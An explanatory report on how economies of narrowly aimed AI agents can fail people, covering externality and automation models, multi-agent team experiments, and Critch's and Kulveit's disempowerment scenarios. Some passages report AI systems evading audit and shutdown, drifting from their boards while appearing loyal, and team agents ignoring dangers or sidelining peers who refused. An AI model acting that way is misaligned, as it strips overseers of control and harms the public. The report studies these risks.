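# How economies of AI agents with narrow objectives can fail people

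## Why agents that each do their job can produce a bad result together

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, compare products, place orders and set prices. As this use grows, agents more often deal with other agents whose owners want something different. Economists and AI researchers have begun to worry that the combined result can leave people worse off, even when each agent pursues a goal such as profit, cost or speed exactly as its owner asked.

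The person or firm an agent acts for is its principal. Both terms come from the economics of delegation, where the agent is usually a human, such as a manager or a lawyer. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply them to AI systems and note that an employer has to use rewards and penalties to influence employees who have their own goals, while the principal of an AI system can choose its goal. In practice that goal is a narrow objective, meaning that it counts only part of what matters to people. Sometimes this is deliberate, since a firm wants profit. Sometimes nobody could write down everything that matters. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this difficulty to writing a contract, which can never cover every case in advance.

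### Ten trucks

Suppose ten delivery firms share the streets of one town, and each has an agent told only to maximise that firm's profit. Each agent can put one extra truck on the road. The truck earns its firm 5. It also slows the traffic, which costs each of the ten firms 1, including the one that sent it. Its noise and fumes do harm worth 3 to the residents.

Each of the ten agents calculates that sending a truck would earn 5 and lose 1 to congestion, for a net gain of 4, so all ten send one.

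| Extra trucks on the road | Each firm that sends one | Each firm that does not | Residents | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −3 | −8 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | −15 | −40 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 | −27 | −72 |
| 10 | −5 | – | −30 | −80 |

With all ten trucks out, each firm has earned 5 and lost 10, which leaves it at minus 5, and the residents are at minus 30. Yet no agent made a mistake, because sending the truck leaves a firm 4 better off than keeping it in the garage, whatever the other nine do. The bottom row is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Cleverer agents would reach the same result faster.

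The bad result comes from costs that the agent's calculation leaves out. Each truck does 13 of damage, and 12 of that falls on people outside the firm that sent it. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on others an externality. Korinek and Balwit add that the people affected must not have agreed to it or been compensated for it. They also warn against trying to eliminate every externality. A truck that earned 50 would still benefit the town as a whole despite its 13 of damage, though the residents might reasonably ask for some of the money.

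An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off. Ten trucks fail that test badly, because every firm and every resident would prefer none. But the test is a weak one. Look at the row with a single truck. The town as a whole loses 8, and still the outcome is Pareto efficient, because taking that truck off the road would cost its owner 4. So "efficient" in this sense does not mean good, or fair. (The first welfare theorem, a famous result in economics, gives conditions under which competitive markets reach Pareto efficient outcomes. Unpriced harm of the truck kind violates them.)

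Counting what the economy produces doesn't help either, because the 50 that the ten trucks bring in appears in the firms' sales, while the residents' 30 appears in nobody's accounts. Human welfare means how well people's lives go, including the lives of people with little money, and it can fall while output rises. Korinek and Balwit show how easily a formula hides this. If an extra unit of consumption is assumed to be worth the same to everybody, maximising welfare means maximising total consumption, regardless of who gets it. A rule that judges a society by its worst-off member would rank the same outcomes quite differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, in places uses "welfare" for how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, and states that this does not mean wellbeing.

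### Race, collusion, exclusion

The trucks are an example of a race, in which agents harm each other and bystanders because each gains by going further than it would want everyone to go. Hammond and colleagues class such cases as "conflict", which they define broadly enough to include wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared fishery. They give the everyday example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, nobody can get a table. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same structure in a shared energy reserve, where a withdrawal that meets one agent's current demand leaves less for the group later.

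A race can harm outsiders even when it doesn't hurt the firms in it. If the congestion cost in the example drops from 1 to 0.4 per firm, all ten trucks still go out and each firm ends at plus 1, but the residents still lose 30. The firms no longer have a reason to object, and an observer who looked only at them would see no problem.

In collusion, unlike in a race, the agents all gain, and customers pay more. Suppose the ten agents set delivery fees as well as send trucks. If each undercuts the rest, fees fall towards cost. If each has learned that undercutting brings retaliation, fees can stay high even if the firms never communicate. Experiments on pricing software have examined whether this happens. Collusion comes from too much cooperation and a race from too little, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. Ten agents that have learned to leave their trucks in the garage for the common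 good of the ten firms have learned much of what they would need to keep fees high.

In the pattern this report calls exclusion, people lose influence because the economy no longer needs them as workers, or because they matter less as buyers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the main source for this pattern, that economies serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people to do the work and spend the wages they earn. In the truck example, each agent replaces its drivers with software because software is cheaper. The drivers lose their wages and order fewer parcels, so the agents send the trucks where the money now is, perhaps to other companies' automated warehouses. The harm reaches people through wages and prices, not directly as a truck's fumes do, but Korinek and Balwit still count it as an externality, of the kind economists call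 pecuniary. Exclusion is also the most speculative of the three patterns, because races and cartels have been known for centuries but there has never been a rich economy that could do without most people's labour.

### Aligning one agent and aligning a system

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals it is supposed to pursue, but this definition doesn't specify whose goals those are. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system does what its operator wants regardless of the effects on others, from social alignment, which takes into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system does exactly what it was built to do, which is to maximise the time people spend on a social network, and its developer changes nothing after learning that it is polarising users.

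Every agent in the trucking example is already in full direct alignment with its firm, so more direct alignment cannot help. The colluding agents are delivering the profit their firms asked for, and an agent that replaces drivers with cheaper software is following its instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents fail to achieve a shared goal because they get in each other's way, and common standards can often fix this. Hammond and colleagues tested two models, one trained on American and one on Indian rules for making way for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, so an agreed rule would have solved the problem. Conflict and collusion are harder to fix because, as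 *Institutional AI* argues, they result from agents successfully pursuing what is profitable.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) formalizes this point in a mathematical model where several AI systems act for several people. It separates the problem of control, between an agent and the person it acts for, from the problem of cooperation among the agents, and divides each into alignment and capability. Good outcomes require alignment and capability in both, so agents that are perfectly controlled can still produce a bad result if they fail to cooperate.

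The system might avoid such results if every agent had good values of its own. Nobody has to build a pure profit-maximiser, and the companies behind today's leading language models train them to refuse harmful requests and to consider third parties. An agent that counted everyone's losses would calculate 5 − 10 − 3 = −8 and leave the truck where it was. Korinek and Balwit accept in principle that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve both the direct problem and the social one, at least while the operator correctly understood what society wants.

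*Artificial Social Intelligence*, by Tennenholtz and Madmon, describes research on lenders who each use a fair credit-scoring program, meaning that creditworthy applicants from two social groups have the same chance of approval. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in each group. In one group they happen to approve different halves, so every creditworthy applicant can get a loan. In the other they approve the same half, and the rest get no loan at all. The market as a whole then fails the fairness test that each lender passes. Inspecting either program alone would not reveal the problem.

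Experiments with language models point the same way. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal for a client, in situations modelled on real enforcement cases by US federal agencies. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well the proposals fitted the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With the model Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. One mechanism was that when some agents declined to take part, the others stopped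 emailing them and carried on.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, then looked for the cause. In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The brief asked for at least 95% of cases caught and an average cost of no more than $1,000, but no program could meet both requirements. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote the program than when a lone agent did. For two weaker models the gap was about 5 points or less, though on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all. Agents in teams kept to their own modules. They were less likely than lone agents to check whether the assembled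 program was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away a danger they saw. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses studies like these in its own argument, but concedes that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Each team also had one owner and one goal, unlike ten rival delivery firms. Rivalry is unlikely to make matters easier, but neither experiment tested that.

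Good conduct by a single agent still helps. In the table, if one firm out of ten keeps its truck at home, the residents are 3 better off, the other nine firms gain 1 each, and the total improves from minus 80 to minus 72. Hammond and colleagues report that in simulated dilemmas of this sort, agents with a built-in dislike of unequal outcomes cooperate better. But the firm that keeps its truck at home falls from minus 5 to minus 9, so its owner has good reason to switch to a less scrupulous agent. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar problem in bargaining. Because principals can choose an agent's preferences almost freely, they may compete to field the toughest negotiator and destroy some of the value they could have shared. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment worked because somebody gave it authority over the other agents' work. Nobody has that authority over competing firms unless a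 law, a regulator or an agreement creates it.

### Agents in the shops

Until recently this was mostly a thought experiment, at least on the buyers' side. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about two thousand times as much. Agent orders are growing quickly, however. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) put them at 197 times the level of the previous peak season across the company's network of merchants. Forter sells services to those merchants and the starting point was close to zero, so the multiple is a poor guide to how large the trade will become. On the sellers' side, software has set prices on digital platforms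 for years, but the prospect of agents on both sides of the same sale is new.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, which is useful when few people have thought it through, but it doesn't show how likely those events are. A formal model, like the one of the trucks, proves that a result follows from its assumptions, but not that any real street has those numbers. Experiments show what particular agents do in conditions the researcher controls, and they are easy to repeat, although Hammond and colleagues want more work on how well such tests match real deployments. Field data are valuable because they come from real markets where people gained or lost money. But it is hard to establish cause from them, because when a price rises after a firm adopts an algorithm, something else has usually changed as well.

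## Scenarios in which the economy stops depending on people

The idea that an economy could keep growing without people is older than today's AI agents. In the blog post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but at every stage it serves somebody who wants something other than profit.

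Suppose a battery company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a better-performing program. Each change is a sound business decision. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would keep building mines, railways and factories, and the statistics would show healthy growth, but hardly any of this activity would produce something people use. Scott Alexander called this an ascended economy.

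His simplest version has only two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand forever, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. But Alexander doubted that such a loop would form. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones had to sell to companies that sold to people, and nobody has a reason to finance a loop that never pays anything out. The chain of ownership should also always end at a human shareholder. The exception he could think of was a loop that formed by accident. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and any consumer, and each layer's aims differed slightly from those of the layer it served, the hundredth might be doing something very strange. He gave a small real example of an accidental loop, in which two bidding algorithms pushed the price of a book on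 fly genetics above $20 million.

He also worried that nobody could regulate such companies. A ride-hailing program that paid for its own computing power would have no office to raid and no executive to fine. Still, he didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anybody had time to build an economy around it.

### The production web

Five years later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) gave a reason the loop might form without an accident. Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had also worked as an algorithmic stock trader, explained it through a story about companies buying useful software.

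The story begins with a program that studies a company's cash flow, work processes and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff and settle disputes without them. Companies use it to replace managers and sometimes chief executives, and those that hold back start to lose business.

The most automated companies are then the best trading partners for each other, because they reply faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively. Mostly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, can supply all its own needs. One member develops an engineering version of the software, which can improve the management version. Within a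 few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

So far almost everybody seems to gain, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. The courts are little help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are harmed, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. Production gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

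The early steps require only that managers keep buying software that raises profits. Most of the dispute about the scenario concerns the later steps, which require owners, courts and governments all to fail, for years, to take back control of companies over which they nominally have authority.

### Why Critch changes who automates first

Critch tells four versions of the story, all ending in human extinction. In the second, software replaces engineers first and managers later. In the third, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new firms, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In the fourth, the situation becomes uncontrollable in a little over a year. Bargaining programs with no human management make deals with almost every major company, build free houses on a vast scale, and give homeowners cars and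 yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation.

The versions all involve what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. One may wander off and catch up again, and different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

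In the production web, competition to produce more takes the place of a shared plan. A company that keeps its human managers loses customers to one that replaces them, no matter which company does so first. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one AI system, or one company, would not be enough. He wants developers to give agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and societies to reduce the competitive pressure, though he admits that nobody has worked out how much pressure would be tolerable.

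Each added detail normally makes a forecast less likely, but by retelling the story, Critch shows that many of his details could be wrong without affecting the ending. The ending does depend on his assumption that competition punishes inefficiency quickly and nearly everywhere. One reader of the post objected that big companies can survive for a long time without being efficient, and that customers may turn against firms that automate too eagerly. A local monopoly, for example, can keep its human managers for decades.

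### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, cite both Alexander and Critch and extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. Their version needs no sudden jump in AI abilities and no plot by the machines. Each AI system could do exactly what its operator asked. They make six claims:

1. Economies and governments broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
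2. People keep them this way by two means. They steer on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they supply work and thought that the systems cannot do without.
3. If AI takes over that work, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where an economy or a government already rewards harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
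5. Trouble in one system makes the others worse, as when companies spend their profits on changing the law.
6. If several systems drift at once, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

People deliberately influence the economy through boycotts, strikes, and donations, and by choosing employers or brands on principle. AI weakens each of these. An industry that people refuse to work for on moral grounds could use AI instead, and a strike costs an employer little if AI can replace the strikers.

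Kulveit and colleagues think the other kind of influence matters more, although people rarely notice it. Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas help to provide it, mostly because they want an income. Customers can pay for it because they also do work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output and pay for labour is about 60%, so people do most of the buying and earn most of the income through work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do others. If AI could do nearly all tasks, wages would no longer be the main way for money to reach households, and firms would have less reason to make what households want.

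The paper lists four incentives for firms to replace people with AI. One is competition, since a firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Another is scale. It takes years to train an accountant, but anyone with enough computing power can copy a program, and the copies can work through the night. Regulation also favours software, because employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum", which was too strong even in January 2025, when the European Union and China both had binding AI rules. But those rules don't make software as expensive to employ as a person, so the incentive remains. The last incentive is expectation. If students think software will soon do a job, they stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training. The resulting shortage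 of skilled people makes the software more necessary. This could happen before the software can do the job well, and even if the forecast is wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests an intermediate stage. Workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team might outcompete others by working faster while its human members let the assistant's judgement replace their own. A person would still sign the work, but it might no longer reflect their values.

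How bad this gets depends on whether people stay rich. Under relative disempowerment, they remain well off, perhaps through shares, government payments or a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of economic decisions and resources. Growth looks excellent, but most activity might eventually go into computing projects that no human understands or has any use for. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls. Many readers may disagree, and a comfortable person who never had much influence over the economy might not miss it.

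Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the infrastructure behind food or housing because other customers pay better. Some things could still be very cheap, and Kulveit and colleagues mention virtual entertainment and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

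### The comparison with oil states

The paper cites rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, as evidence of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' work. These governments have less reason than those funded by workers' taxes to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues fear that democracies would move in the same direction if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages.

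This complicates the obvious remedy of taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money. People would keep their incomes but would depend on the government to go on paying, while the government would depend less on them. The paper describes this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI systems with human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation have to go to somebody, and that the protection against most kinds of disempowerment will be political. That is reasonable but incomplete, because Kulveit and colleagues expect political protection to weaken.

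*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil-rich states to argue that legislators should tax AI use early, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, whose citizens are fairly prosperous by world standards but have little say in how their country is run. The Gulf monarchies therefore look much more like examples of relative than absolute disempowerment.

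Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which counts against any claim that such income ruins a government by itself. Its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, and this supports the advice to act early. However, the comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. A government that automated those jobs as well would remove this restraint, which limits even dictators today.

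### How fast accumulators win

Critch argued that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to beat those that want something else, such as good relationships with their children. In the comments under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the resource-seeking entities would win, but only "very, very slowly".

His example is a person who saves 95% in a world where the average is 99%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. A simple calculation gives an even smaller loss. Suppose everyone earns the same return on wealth, and each person's wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of that return they save. While the average fortune grows 10,000-fold, the 95% saver's grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. The saver's share of the economy is then 6,900/10,000, or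 69% of what it was at the start. Here is the same calculation for people who save less:

| Fraction of income saved (average: 99%) | Wealth grows by a factor of | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 17% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.1% |

The top row supports Christiano. A person could spend five times the average share of their income and still keep most of their position through a period of growth far larger than any in history. He thinks keeping people safe and comfortable would cost little enough for the top row to apply, and he adds that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

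The bottom row is less comforting. Christiano puts the global savings rate at about 25% today, and people who kept saving at that rate among near-perfect accumulators would lose almost their whole share. Their disempowerment would be relative, because they would still be ten times richer. But if the price of land rose in step with the economy, they could afford only a thousandth as much land as before. Competition for a scarce resource can therefore turn a relative loss into an absolute one, an effect economists have studied in formal models.

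The result also depends on whether people spend a fraction of their wealth or of their income. Suppose wealth earns 10% a year, and one person spends 5% of their wealth each year while everybody else spends 1%. After 10,000-fold growth, that person's share of total wealth is about 1% of what it was. Returns may also differ between people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs.

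### Whose firms are they?

Christiano's other objection resembles Alexander's point about human shareholders. If every firm in the production web did what its shareholders wanted, it would still automate, trade with the other firms and invest as much as it usefully could. But the shareholders could take money out whenever they liked, and if oxygen were running short, the firm would work as hard to secure it as to build factories. Christiano asked at what point such a firm starts to act against its owners. If the owners can't get their money back, he argued, then the AI is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the best response is to get better at making each system do what its owner wants.

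Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of its company. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can arrange a deal, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and notes that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. The result is practically zero, but the arithmetic applies only if small errors multiply and nobody corrects them.

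Christiano disagreed, replying that an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of the failure that alignment research is trying to prevent. Another commenter doubted that governments would do nothing, arguing that they would learn of the danger in time if their own AI advisers were honest, and that a few powers control enough of the world economy to impose a slowdown. Critch thought that pressure between countries could weaken their control too gradually to trigger such a response.

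Christiano seems to be right on the narrow point, since nothing in Critch's story shows a firm that is loyal to its owners and also leaves them to suffocate. But the boards' dilemma shows why owners might knowingly accept less loyal firms, so the two accounts are closer than they first seemed. A bigger gap in Christiano's case is that both of his objections concern people who own something. Someone who lives on wages and has no savings starts with a share of zero, which is still zero after being multiplied by 6,900. Firms could be perfectly loyal to their shareholders and have no reason to feed anybody else. Taxes or public share ownership could fill that gap, but that again raises the question of why the state would pay.

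### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the people in these scenarios hardly react. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence makes the next one easier, but Jedlička finds no mechanism by which a loss provokes a reaction that slows the process. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, activists have held hunger strikes, and opponents have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička adds that if the public believes AI caused a round of layoffs, it matters little whether it really did.

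Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely. The European Union has stronger worker protection and social security, the Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate in China, and the United States has left more to voluntary standards. Disruption might therefore arrive at different speeds and meet different responses. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of very advanced AI causes an upheaval large enough to redirect the technology, possibly before it exists. If many people came to expect disempowerment, their reaction could then help prevent it.

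The criticism is partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues never examine the conditions under which people might succeed in stopping the process. They do discuss why people might fail. They say companies would use their wealth to influence law and opinion, automated security forces could predict and suppress protests, and countries that held back would fall behind. They also propose taxes and compulsory human oversight, which they expect to work mostly as stopgaps.

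Jedlička's historical examples are also inconclusive. The looms and threshing machines stayed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of both revolts was often short-lived. Strikes work when an employer needs the strikers, as the film studios needed writers. If AI removes that need, people will have the most leverage early on, when they have the least reason to use it because jobs are still plentiful and the new goods are cheap. Jedlička does not claim to know what would happen. The future might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and a failed revolt could strengthen the people it was aimed at.

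### From a story to a probability

The scenarios are coherent, but they depend on several premises. AI would have to do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. Competition would have to force firms to adopt it and keep adopting it after the dangers became clear. People would have to lose their wages without gaining ownership or payments they could rely on, and governments and the public would have to respond too late or too weakly. Researchers can examine these premises separately, with models of competition between firms or with data on wages, and disproving any one of them would seriously weaken the argument.

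In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that a race of this general kind would cause human extinction this century. By 2024, in a statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand over control to AI and die out as a result. Both numbers are personal judgements, and the people arguing with him in 2021 had read the same story and thought it much less likely.

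*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a world in which AI systems draw governments' attention towards visible crises and away from long-term dangers. In the simulation, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopted some standard safeguards. Because Sahoo built the mechanisms of decline into the model, these figures estimate how fast the decline could happen, not how likely it is.

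## A model of firms that automate too much

People lose their place in the economy only if firms keep replacing workers after everyone can see where it leads. Firms have some reason to stop, since workers are also customers and need money to buy what firms sell. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which firms foresee the loss of customers perfectly and still automate too much. The model has the same structure as the example of the ten delivery trucks, with lost sales in place of congestion.

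### The firms and their customers

Suppose an industry has N identical firms. Each has a fixed number of task positions, each filled by a worker at wage w. An AI system can do the same task for c, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each firm chooses the fraction α of its tasks to automate. It automates the easiest tasks first, so the cost of integrating AI into the next task is kα, which rises as the firm automates more.

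Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. A worker who loses a job to AI recovers a fraction η (eta) of the lost income through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The firms' owners spend nothing on these products, and the remaining customers, who come from outside, spend a fixed amount.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
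|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms | 10 |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.30 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated task | 0.70 |
| k | How fast integration costs rise | 1 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend in the industry | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost income that displaced workers recover | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses per automated task | 0.35 |

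Most of these values are ones that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration. None is an estimate for a real industry.

### Why each firm goes too far

The firms' products are identical and sell at one price, so each firm takes a tenth of the industry's revenue. When one firm automates a task, the industry loses 0.35 in sales, but that firm loses only 0.035. Its nine rivals lose the other 0.315. In general, if automating a task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ, the firm that automates it loses only ℓ/N, where N is the number of firms.

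A firm goes on automating until the saving on the next task only just covers the integration cost and the firm's own lost sales, which happens when s = kα + ℓ/N. Rearranged, this gives

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.70 − 0.035 = 66.5%.

If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole loss, and would stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k = 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%.

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, or 31.5 percentage points.

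When every firm automates the same fraction α, profit per task position changes by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 compared with no automation. The gain is 0.061 at 35% automation and 0.012 at 66.5%, so by racing each other to automate, the firms lose four-fifths of what AI could have earned them. They still end up slightly better off than without AI, but if displaced workers recovered less than about 26% of their income instead of 30%, the race would leave the firms worse off.

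Foresight doesn't help, because a firm loses the same sales to its rivals' layoffs whatever it does. Its best choice is to automate 66.5% of its work, whether the other nine firms automate everything or nothing. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy.

The workers do much worse. Their income per task position falls from 1 to 0.76 when firms automate 35% of tasks, and to 0.53 when they automate 66.5%. So the "jointly best" rate is best only for the owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose that benchmark to show that there is a case for restraint even if nobody cares about workers. In this example, someone who gave workers' income one-third of the weight and profits two-thirds would ban automation entirely.

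### More rivals and better AI

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Profit gain per task position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 |

A monopolist bears the full loss of sales caused by its layoffs, so it automates the right amount. With each additional competitor, a firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes, and firms automate further beyond that amount. Free entry by new firms doesn't fix this, because entry stops when profits are too low to attract anyone, whether or not automation is at a sensible level.

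Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that better AI widens the gap, which is true in one sense of "better", where AI gets more done per task than a person. A firm that automates more than its rivals then produces more and takes a larger share of the industry's revenue, which gives it an extra reason to automate. When all ten firms automate more, their shares don't change. If AI produces 20% more per task, and outside customers spend 1 for every task position, the firms automate 85% of tasks instead of 66.5%. The jointly best rate remains 35%, because in this model customers' total spending doesn't depend on how much the industry produces.

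Making AI cheaper raises both rates equally and doesn't change the gap between them, but making it easier to integrate eventually closes the gap. Once k falls below 0.35, automating everything is the best choice for the firms both individually and collectively, so by the model's definition they aren't automating too much. But workers have by then lost 70% of their income, so the gap can be small even when the result for people is very bad.

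The theory predicts that profits will fall as firms make mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small competitors, and researchers could check this. Cost-cutting technology normally raises profits, at least for a while, so the pattern would be hard to explain otherwise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for it in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They accept that layoffs are not yet large enough for the pattern to show.

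### Remedies that miss, and a tax that doesn't

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, with or without a job. Every firm sells more, but automating one more task still saves 0.70 and costs the firm 0.035 in sales, so the rate stays at 66.5%. A tax on profits doesn't change the rate either, because the choice that gives a firm its largest profit before a 20% tax also gives it the largest profit after the tax. Either policy could still greatly help people who have lost their jobs, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note about basic income. Their finding that basic income doesn't change the rate applies only to payments that don't depend on displacement. Paying only displaced workers raises η, which narrows the gap.

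Worker ownership reduces excess automation surprisingly little. If every firm gave all its profit to its workers, automation would fall from 66.5% to 63.6%. No firm would do this voluntarily, because each dollar it gave away would bring back only 5 cents in sales.

An agreement among all ten firms to stop at 35% would raise every firm's profit, but a firm that broke it and went to 66.5% would raise its own gain from 0.061 to 0.111, while each of the others would lose 0.011. Firms that deal with each other for years can sometimes maintain such an agreement by punishing firms that break it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here, because rivals can't easily see how much of a firm's work AI does and a firm can't quickly undo a mass layoff.

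They recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. In the example, the tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 0.315 for each automated task. The firm already loses 0.035 per task, so the tax raises its loss to the full 0.35, and it stops automating at 35%.

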